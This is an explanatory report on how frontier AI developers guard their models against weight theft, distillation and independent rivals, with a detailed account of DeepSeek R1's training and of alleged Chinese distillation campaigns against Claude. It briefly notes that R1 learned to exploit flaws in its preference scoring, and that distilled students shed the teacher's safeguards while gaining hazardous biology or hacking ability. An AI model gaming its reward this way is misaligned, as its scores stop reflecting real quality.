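# What Protects Frontier AI Models from Being Copied, and Whether Access to Them Will Be Locked Up

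## What there is to protect, and three ways to lose it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the American companies best known for building them, spend hundreds of millions of dollars to train one, keep it on servers that they or their cloud partners run, and charge customers for its answers. Other developers, most of the leading ones Chinese, let anyone download models that are nearly as capable. Investors, governments and customers want to know how the American companies can keep their lead, and for how long. Much of the answer depends on what a company has once it has trained a model.

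### A very expensive file

A frontier AI developer mainly has a file of numbers to protect. A language model passes text through many layers of simple processing units, and each connection between two units has a strength, a number called a weight. Training sets the weights. The developer feeds the model examples, and when the model gets one wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

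The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, divides model development into stages. Pre-training comes first and uses most of the computing power. Over weeks or months, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips train the model on billions or trillions of examples, producing a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer refines the base model with chosen examples of good answers, and with rewards for output that people prefer or that a computer can confirm is correct, such as code. This stage needs less computing power but much more human labour. Engineers then add filters, search tools and a chat window to turn the model into a product ready to sell.

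*The Rise of Open Weights*, by the software consultancy Scott Logic, explains that once a model is trained, running it requires only the weights and a description of the architecture, not the training data. Running the model also costs many orders of magnitude less than training it. So a very large investment ends up in a file that can be copied like any other.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published one such file in July 2026. The technical paper, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 104 billion for any one token (a word or a piece of a word). The download is about 1.56 terabytes, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here*. That is a little over half a byte per parameter, and it fits on a single portable drive. Running the model is harder than storing it, because the hardware must keep all 2.8 trillion parameters within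 quick reach even though each step uses only a few per cent of them. Anyone who has the file can run the model if they also have enough chips, but Moonshot recommends data-centre equipment.

### Selling answers, or giving away the weights

Most customers of a frontier company never have access to the file containing its model's weights. Instead, their software sends a request through an interface called an API to the company's server, which runs the request through the weights and sends back an answer. A model is closed if people can use it only through an API or its maker's own apps and cloud partners, and open-weight if anyone may download its weights.

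The difference is largely one of control. A provider that serves a model through an API can decide who uses it, monitor what they do and withdraw a bad version. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer gives up all of these controls when it publishes the weights. It also notes that a company can open a closed model at any time but nobody can undo the release. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own weights, co-wrote the framework, so these points are not a complaint from a closed-model competitor. A hosting site can delete its copy, which stops casual users, but copies that people have already downloaded remain.

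Companies can share a model to different degrees. Some let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API without handing over the weights. Others publish training code and data along with the weights, though few developers of leading models do. Most "open" models are therefore open-weight rather than open source in the usual sense, because outsiders can run and modify them but lack the materials to recreate them from scratch. A company can also take different approaches with different models. OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025 but kept GPT-5 closed.

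A download may also come with conditions. Meta's Llama 2 licence required any company with 700 million or more monthly users to ask for permission. Such terms are hard to enforce against someone who already has the file. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users had adopted Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all still depend on closed models for their business, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). If customers could get the same answers from a free download, the companies could charge only for the service around the model.

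### The moat, and a memo from 2023

Investors call whatever prevents that a moat, meaning a lasting advantage that lets a firm keep its profits despite competition. The metaphor goes back to Warren Buffett, who told readers of Fortune in 1999 to look above all at "the durability" of a company's advantage. Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*, lists several common kinds: size that lowers costs, patents, a high cost of entry, and a strong brand. A better product is a moat only if rivals cannot match it, or if the firm can keep replacing it with something better before they do.

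Luke Sernau, the engineer in Daniel's title, circulated a memo inside Google in early April 2023 arguing that the company had no moat. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text on 4 May in the newsletter SemiAnalysis as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, warning that it was one employee's opinion and that they did not share it. Sernau wrote that while Google and OpenAI watched each other, hobbyists and university groups working with freely available models had been overtaking both. He said they were doing with $100 and a 13-billion-parameter model what Google struggled to do with $10 million and a 540-billion-parameter model.

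Their main tool was low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of corrections to them. These corrections can be several thousand times smaller than a full update. Sernau wrote that experimenting with language models now took "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop". He concluded that people would not pay for a restricted model when free ones of similar quality existed, and that Google should publish some smaller models of its own.

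Some of his evidence was weak even then. One free model had reached "parity" with Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, but GPT-4, another AI model, had judged the comparison, and Sernau himself called the method suspect. More importantly, the evening with the laptop only adjusted LLaMA, a model that Meta had already paid to train. The memo showed that adapting a good model had become very cheap, but it offered much less evidence on whether making one had.

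Commentators disagree about whether the memo was right. By August 2026 OpenAI had raised money at a valuation of $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion. Swift (2026), in *The moats are still shallow but the stakes are much higher*, calls those valuations a bet that the memo was wrong, though he thinks it is a poor bet. Scott Logic treats the memo as a prediction that came true when Chinese open-weight models caught up in the middle of 2026. Both readings are possible because the memo combined the claim that rivals would match the models with the claim that customers would then stop paying.

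### Three routes

The timeline at the end of the memo is still useful because it includes an example of each way a developer can lose a lead, all within five weeks in early 2023.

On 24 February Meta announced LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers only. A week later they were widely available online. On 19 March a team from several universities released Vicuna, made for $300 by training LLaMA further on conversations with ChatGPT. On 28 March the chip company Cerebras released models in the style of OpenAI's GPT-3 that it had trained from scratch, following published research on how to use computing power efficiently.

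*Someone takes the weights.* A thief gets the whole model as it was when stolen and can remove its safeguards. He needs enough chips to run the model but does not have to train it. He does not necessarily get the methods for building the next one, so the stolen model loses value as the developer makes better ones. LLaMA's weights leaked from a limited release, without a break-in at a data centre. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says there was no confirmed, public case of anyone stealing a closed model's weights as of December 2025, but a company that had lost its weights might not know it or might not disclose it. The protections against theft are the security of servers and staff, which is the subject of RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, and the threat of legal action afterwards.

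*Someone copies the behaviour.* A rival can collect the model's answers and train its own model to imitate them, without obtaining the file. This is called distillation. A provider can forbid it in its terms of service and limit or monitor API output, but cannot prevent it completely, because the answers are what it sells. Vicuna's makers trained it on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a public website, which required no account and avoided the restrictions on OpenAI's API.

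People disagree about how much damage copying does, and those arguing about it have money at stake. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells the model answers that distillers train on. He wrote in July 2026 that distillation needs far less computing than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it. The same month Nvidia, which sells chips to whoever wants to train or run a model, joined Microsoft (2026) and other companies in signing a letter that urged Washington not to confuse distillation, an ordinary and widely used technique, with unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models.

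*Someone builds an equal.* A rival with its own chips, data and researchers may develop an equally good model without taking anything, and contracts and guards can't prevent that. The obstacles are the price and supply of chips and the leading developers' unpublished knowledge. Sernau doubted that such knowledge would stay secret. Google's researchers kept leaving for other companies, he wrote, so one should assume that the competition knew everything Google knew. Amodei argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and he wants Washington to stop sales of those chips to China.

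| Route | What the rival gains | What it still needs | What stands in its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing the weights | The complete model as of that day | Chips to run it | Security of servers and staff; trade-secret law |
| Copying from answers | Similar behaviour, at least on the kinds of task it sampled | A base model and chips to train it | Terms of service; limits and monitoring at the API |
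| Building independently | A model of its own and the skill to make another | Many more chips, data, experienced people | Cost and supply of chips; unpublished know-how |

Real cases tend to mix these categories. Vicuna combined leaked weights with copied answers. A well-funded developer can do its own pre-training and then use a competitor's answers for part of the post-training. It is very hard for outsiders to tell how much each contributed to the result.

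The table omits speed and customer lock-in because they reduce what an equal model is worth to a rival but don't stop the rival from getting one. If the leader releases a better model every few months, a copy is soon out of date. Customers who have built their software and habits around one product may stay with it even when a free equivalent appears.

### Two meanings of "locked up"

People who worry that the best AI is being "locked up" can mean either that the developer never releases the weights or that a contract or government order limits who may use the model. Anyone with a credit card can buy access to most models with private weights.

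Anthropic's releases of June 2026 show that access to a model can change while its weights stay private. On 9 June the company released Fable 5 to the general public. It also released Mythos 5, which went mostly to organisations it had vetted, according to the German broadcaster DW. It did not publish the weights of either model. Fortune (2026) reported that three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from providing either model to any foreign national, including those living in the United States, and that Anthropic switched both off for everyone. According to Scott Logic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to comply. By August Anthropic was again offering a public version and a less restricted one for vetted partners, and it had kept the weights private all summer.

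A model can also have open weights but restricted use. Anyone could download Llama 2's weights, but its licence required the very largest companies to get permission first. The provider of a closed model can enforce a limit on use by refusing requests, whereas the provider of an open-weight model has to find the user and go to court.

Companies and governments mostly justify limits on use by the harm a model could do, and in Anthropic's case the concern was hacking. These limits also affect competition, because when fewer people can use a model, fewer can collect its answers for a rival, and the company has fewer paying customers.

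Sceptics say a frontier AI company has only three defences against rivals. It has contracts, which bind those who sign them. It keeps its weights and methods secret, partly by guarding its servers. And it has compute, the chips a rival would need to train or run an equal model. Know-how that stays when employees leave, speed, and customers' reluctance to switch might also hold rivals back.

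## DeepSeek R1 and what it changed

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's best reasoning model at mathematics and coding. OpenAI had kept its method secret, and most people assumed that competing would take a huge budget, so R1 became a test of how well secrecy and compute protect a frontier model.

### What OpenAI kept back

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024. Before answering, o1 writes a long reasoning trace, in which it works through the problem and can check a step or start again. OpenAI said in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for America's best high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems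 on the first attempt. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, solved 9%.

The announcement did not include the algorithm, the reward or the training data. OpenAI also hid the reasoning traces and showed users a summary instead. It said it wanted to monitor the raw traces for signs of manipulation, but it also listed "competitive advantage" as a reason. Customers still paid for the hidden text, which Willison called frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

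The leading companies also expected costs to keep rising. In mid-2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic projected that training a new model could eventually cost more than $100 billion, according to ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water*. A company hoping to match o1 seemed to need an unpublished method and a lot of money, and it could not study o1's reasoning for clues.

### What DeepSeek published

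DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI's announcement. It published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell them with almost no conditions. DeepSeek also released an experimental version called R1-Zero and six smaller models trained on R1's answers. It kept the training data private.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the paper released with the weights, describes the training in enough detail for other laboratories to try it. The version published in Nature that September expanded the account.

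DeepSeek started from V3, a model it had released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek had pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Before any reasoning training, V3 solved about 16% of the AIME problems.

The team then gave it questions whose answers a computer could check, such as maths problems with a known result and programming tasks with tests. The model made 16 attempts at each question. A program gave an attempt 1 point if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, whatever the reasoning looked like. (It also rewarded the model for marking where its reasoning ended and its answer began, which the example below ignores.) The algorithm, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

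advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success on a hard question counts for more. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

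GRPO keeps the model from changing too much at once by capping the effect of any single update and penalising the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second model, usually about as big as the first, to predict how well each attempt will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves memory and computing. When Guo and colleagues compared the two on a small model, a carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO, so these savings were GRPO's main advantage. DeepSeek had already published GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1.

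R1-Zero had only this training, with no examples of good reasoning to learn from. Over 10,400 steps, each with 512 attempts, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its attempts grew longer, and it began to go back over its work. The word "wait" was rare in its reasoning at first but became common after step 8,000.

The same recipe had failed when the team first tried it on smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. These models started repeating themselves as their answers got longer, and they did not improve on the AIME. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that a strong base model gets more answers right at the start, so it has more rewards to learn from. DeepSeek also gave up on two more elaborate methods: scoring each step of the reasoning, and searching through possible solutions as the Go program AlphaGo searches through moves.

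R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. To turn it into a usable product, the team went back to the V3 base model and trained it in four stages:

1. They fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable solutions. R1-Zero had produced the originals, and human annotators and V3 had rewritten them. The AIME score after this stage was 59.0%.
2. They repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. The score rose to 74.0%.
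3. They had the resulting model answer many questions, kept about 600,000 correct answers, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set. This took the score to 78.1%.
4. They ran a last round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded answers that people would probably prefer. They used the preference rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because with more the model learned to exploit flaws in the scoring. R1 finished at 79.8%.

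After all four stages, R1 was only two points better than R1-Zero on the AIME. The extra stages mostly improved how R1 handled ordinary requests. On ArenaHard, a test of open-ended questions, R1-Zero scored 53.6 and R1 scored 92.3.

On the same AIME, R1 scored 79.8%, and OpenAI reported 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1. DeepSeek used OpenAI's published scores because it had trouble accessing o1 from China. On the 2025 exam, which neither model could have seen in training, o1 averaged 12.0 out of 15 and R1 averaged 11.3. The gap was much wider on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, where o1 scored 47% and R1 scored 30%. Epoch AI found o1 ahead on six of the 11 benchmarks with scores for both models. It thought o1 was probably a little better overall, since developers tend to publish results that favor their own models.

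### What the $5.6 million paid for

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training V3, the base model for R1, at about $6 million. Many people came to believe that DeepSeek had built R1 for that amount. DeepSeek first published a cost for R1's own training in the Nature version of the R1 paper, eight months after releasing the model. It calculated both costs by multiplying the hours its Nvidia H800 chips had run by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

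| Training run | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: making the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

Some commentators suspected DeepSeek of hiding how many chips it had used. Epoch AI checked the V3 figure and found it plausible. It estimated from the model's size and the amount of training text that pre-training took about 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could do that in 55 days while running at only 23% of their theoretical speed. Epoch thought the cost was, if anything, high for a model of this design. It also guessed that R1's additional training had cost around $1 million, over three times what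 DeepSeek later reported.

The total still leaves out most of the cost of running an AI company. DeepSeek excludes its earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. The R1 figure has no entry for the trials on smaller models, some of which used a different type of chip, or for the two ideas the team abandoned. The total also omits salaries and the cost of gathering and cleaning trillions of tokens of text.

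In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay published about a week after R1's release, Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H800's generation, worth about $1 billion. He said nobody could be sure this was true. If it was, DeepSeek had about 24 times as many chips as it used for V3 and, by his guess, a third to a half as many as a major American AI company.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not billions. V3 was therefore several times cheaper than an American model that was seven to ten months older and, in his view, still better. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, which would put V3 roughly on trend. That conclusion depends heavily on his guess. His own team's published estimate from 2020, which counted only improvements in algorithms,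 was about 1.7-fold a year. Amodei also had reasons to play DeepSeek down, since he runs a competitor and wrote the essay to argue for tighter limits on chip exports to China.

### Did DeepSeek leave out copied data?

In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, raised a different objection to the $5.6 million figure. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls it misleading because it omits "the true cost of the data" that DeepSeek got by distilling American models. The agencies say that the distillation campaign had begun by late 2024 and that DeepSeek used the results to train R1 and V3.

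The agencies list twelve source models, but most of them did not exist in time to help train the January 2025 version of R1. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May. Grok 4 followed in July, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The last three also came out after the period the advisory gives for this copying, which ends in mid-2025.

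The agencies may be referring to later versions. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on combining DeepSeek's models. Copying from Claude 3.7 could have helped with those updates, but copying from GPT-5 could only have helped with even later versions.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are the only models on the list that were clearly available before R1. DeepSeek could have used them to improve R1's writing or general knowledge, but they are an unlikely source of its mathematical reasoning, since GPT-4o solved only 9% of the AIME problems. OpenAI's o1, the obvious model to copy, is not on the list. The advisory says DeepSeek targeted reasoning, but the specific skills it names are mostly ones such as legal work, writing and answering questions.

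DeepSeek denies part of the accusation. Its researchers told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. This denial doesn't cover other companies' models or answers that contain no reasoning. The researchers acknowledged that V3's training text, which they had collected from the web, included many answers written by OpenAI models. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, could not rule out copying. But other laboratories had since tried R1's training method, and he thought their results showed that it probably worked without copying.

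Even if the agencies are right about the copying, DeepSeek may have paid little for the data. R1's 800,000 fine-tuning examples come to about 4.3 billion tokens, which would have cost about $260,000 at o1's list price of $60 per million tokens. DeepSeek would have saved more by not having to do the research behind the copied answers, which the American companies had paid for. The advisory does not dispute DeepSeek's chip hours. In effect, it argues that a company following others can spend less than the leader.

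### How investors and rivals reacted

R1 attracted much more public attention than V3, which had attracted little in December, and on 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost close to $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any American company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Fortune (2025) reported that other chip stocks also fell, including Broadcom by over 19% and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC by more than 15%.

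Amodei called the fall "baffling". It would make sense if cheaper training led AI companies to buy fewer chips, but he argued that when training becomes more efficient, companies spend just as much and get a better model.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered questions on Reddit that Friday. Asked about releasing model weights, he said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that some colleagues disagreed and that changing the strategy was not the company's top priority, VentureBeat reported. He expected OpenAI to keep making better models but to have "less of a lead" than before, according to Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*. OpenAI published its two open-weight models six months later.

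Some people in the industry concluded that a good model was no longer enough. That spring, several of them told Fortune (2025) that business customers wanted the flexibility of open models and that OpenAI's advantage over its competitors was shrinking. The magazine concluded that OpenAI needed "a presence beyond the models". On this view, the moat is the applications people use every day, such as ChatGPT. R1 supports the claim that models had become easier to match, but it offers little evidence on whether an application keeps its customers when a rival has an equally good model.

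### Four beliefs about protection

R1 most weakened the belief that a secret method protects a model. OpenAI still has not had to reveal how it trained o1, and DeepSeek may have trained R1 quite differently. DeepSeek didn't need OpenAI's method because it already had a suitable algorithm, and every competitor had learned from the o1 announcement that reinforcement learning on reasoning worked and that more of it worked better.

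Secrecy may protect the earlier stages of training better than the later ones. Epoch AI thought the hardest part of making R1 was building a strong, cheap base model, and DeepSeek had spent 2024 developing what that required. Epoch estimated that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American companies in how efficiently its software used compute.

The evidence on compute is more mixed. R1 showed that a company could match o1 while spending far less than people had imagined. But in DeepSeek's own experiments, the method failed on the small models and worked on the large ones. Guo and colleagues concluded that going much further might require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, both of which require chips.

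Amodei thought R1 had arrived at an unusual moment, when reasoning training was so new that every company was spending little on it and going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. He expected spending to rise quickly to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars, after which only a few companies would be able to keep up. Eighteen months later, Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3 were still close to the frontier, though Amodei attributed much of this to distillation.

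R1 also made it harder to charge a high price for something an open-weight model can do. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. Epoch AI thought most of the difference was OpenAI's profit margin, because DeepSeek was selling at close to cost. The MIT licence let other companies host R1 too, so DeepSeek could not simply raise the price once customers had switched.

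Closed models were already getting cheaper before R1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost every benchmark and cost about a tenth as much to use. Companies could charge the most for abilities that nobody else offered yet. R1's release was not a test of that, because R1 matched a model OpenAI had announced four months earlier.

If DeepSeek's account is accurate, hiding o1's reasoning traces did not stop it either, because R1-Zero learned only from whether its answers were right. V3 may already have picked up some of o1's reasoning from the web, however. To test this, Guo and colleagues applied their method to a small maths model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 came out. It reached 22% on the AIME, compared with 8% for the version that Alibaba had tuned itself. So a model can learn to reason this way without seeing another model's traces, though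 22% is far below R1's 80%.

Reasoning traces are still very useful to anyone who can get them. Epoch AI noted that fine-tuning on a modest number of traces was enough to turn a base model into a competent reasoner, which might explain why OpenAI wanted to keep its own traces secret. R1 shows its full reasoning to every user. Amodei suspected that this was one of the main reasons it became so popular, and OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3-mini, also displayed its "thinking". A developer that could not see o1's reasoning could now train on R1's instead, with DeepSeek's permission. DeepSeek had already done this successfully with the six small models it released alongside R1.

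## Training a rival on another model's answers

DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model into six small models. American companies and security agencies say that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have also distilled Claude, GPT and Gemini without permission. The method is much the same, but a company that distils someone else's closed model has less access to the model it is learning from.

### From prompts to a trained student

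The company making the student first chooses prompts. A student improves mainly at the kinds of task it is trained on, so a company that wants a better coding assistant collects programming problems. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with the reasoning traces if it can get them. Some answers will be bad, so the company runs code against tests, compares maths answers with known results, and throws out duplicates and refusals. Then it fine-tunes the student, normally a pre-trained model, on the remaining prompts and answers. This makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

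That last step has two versions. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. In the original technique, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities. At each position in the text, training tries to reduce this quantity:

full loss = −Σ p_teacher(v) × log p_student(v), summed over every token v

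A student that has only the teacher's text gets a single term:

text loss = −log p_student(the token the teacher wrote)

Suppose the text so far is "Take the tablets with". The teacher gives "food" 70%, "water" 25% and "milk" 5%, while the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The loss over all three probabilities, using natural logarithms, is 0.87, and it is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If the student is trained only on the teacher's text, the next word might be "food", for a loss of 0.69. Training on that word raises the student's probability for "food" but doesn't reveal the probability the teacher gave "water".

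If the company repeats the prompt many times, though, the teacher writes "food" 70% of the time, "water" 25% and "milk" 5%, and the text losses also average 0.87. (This assumes the provider samples from the model's unaltered probabilities.) The student can therefore learn the same thing from text, but less efficiently, and a company can make up for missing probabilities by collecting more answers.

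An API customer usually has to work this way, because the provider returns only the chosen text and, at most, the probabilities of a few likely tokens. The student may also split words into different tokens than the teacher does, in which case the two models' probabilities don't line up. Anyone running an open-weight teacher can see every token's probability.

People who say that Chinese models "distil from GPT or Claude" mean that they are trained on text those models generated, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* explains. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who used to build open models at the American institute Ai2, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026) that "synthetic data" describes this better.

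A teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. A simple program can check a maths answer but can't judge an essay. A strong model can, by scoring each attempt against a list of criteria. The student then learns from its own scored attempts, so it does not have to imitate the teacher's wording. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against criteria like this.

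The teacher can also write the practice tasks, along with solutions and tests. Anthropic says some distillers wanted tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. A grade may be only a few tokens long, so the amount of text a company collects is a poor guide to how much help it got.

### What the student learns and what it misses

DeepSeek tested whether a small model improves more by imitating a larger model's answers or through reinforcement learning. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo and colleagues describe training two copies of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. One went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths, coding and science problems. The other learned to imitate 800,000 examples generated with R1 and had no reinforcement learning.

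| Test (% correct) | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled copy scored higher on all four tests. On the AIME, it came within about seven points of R1, a model 20 times its size. Guo and colleagues concluded that small models need enormous computing power to learn by reinforcement alone and may still do worse than distilled ones.

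However, the comparison leaves out the cost of training R1. Distillation also requires a stronger model to copy, which a company at the frontier doesn't have. Companies behind the frontier can follow distillation with reinforcement learning, which the DeepSeek team expected would substantially improve the small models.

Reasoning seems to have passed to the students more easily than knowledge. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the AIME problems, compared with GPT-4o's 9.3%. But it scored only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, where GPT-4o scored 49.9% and guessing would score about 25%. A model that small probably has little room for scientific facts, and 800,000 examples cannot cover many of them.

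Public datasets give a rough idea of how much text developers use. Stanford Alpaca, a 2023 set for training chat models, has 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, according to RLHF Book. OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 set for general reasoning, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. The average example grew from roughly 200 tokens to more than 8,000, largely because reasoning traces are much longer than chat answers. Researchers chose these amounts, and a student model may need less.

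Anthropic briefly describes its own distillation experiments in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It says it got significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected, but it gives no figures. It also found that a distilled student could become more capable in dangerous areas of biology or hacking even when the teacher's answers had little to do with either. Claude's safeguards did not carry over. Distillers have little reason to keep examples of a teacher refusing to help, so a student's training data may contain no refusals to copy.

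### The alleged campaigns

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, nearly four-fifths of them by MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had got around this through resellers who spread requests over many accounts. The companies mostly wanted to copy Claude's skill at coding, using tools and carrying out long tasks.

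In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. By September, Anthropic was reporting much higher figures.

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
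|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

Anthropic also named a seventh company, SenseTime, which it said had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. The two Alibaba counts cover overlapping periods, so either the traffic rose steeply in the summer or Anthropic later traced more of it to Alibaba.

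DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report would make a small dataset, with an eighth the number of prompts in OpenThoughts 3. MiniMax's 13 million would make a dataset more than ten times the size of OpenThoughts 3. But an exchange is not necessarily a training example. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their models' work. It says Moonshot saved at least some of these for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help with its research and build software for training models, which could speed up a rival's progress even if none of Claude's answers went into the training data.

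Google described a smaller campaign against Gemini in 2026. The company found more than 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to reproduce the model's reasoning in languages other than English. It said it had noticed the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning traces.

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation in their September advisory. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. Puzzlingly, the models they say Moonshot distilled include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, and GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

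### The evidence and the replies

In its February report, Anthropic said it was highly confident about who was behind each campaign. It compared internet addresses, payment methods and other account data, and some industry partners had seen the same activity on their platforms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched other accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

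An outsider could check these specific claims with the right records, but Anthropic's two reports contain counts, descriptions and a few sample prompts, not the account data. The agencies' advisory may not be independent confirmation, because Anthropic had been sharing its findings with the authorities. Anthropic also has a policy interest in these claims because it supports limits on chip exports. It argued in February that people who don't know about distillation wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the limits have failed.

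The Chinese government responded to the advisory the next day. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry accused Washington of a double standard and threatened to retaliate if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

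The point about American developers has some merit. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling, according to the investment firm Sequoia Capital. But K2.5 is an open model, and Sequoia describes this use as legal, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the equivalent use of their models' answers. In its reply, the ministry defended distillation in general but did not address the fake accounts.

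The companies have said less. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba did not respond when the Global Times asked about the June accusation. The expert it quotes against Anthropic, Tian Feng, used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. DeepSeek's denial to Nature's referees did not cover Claude.

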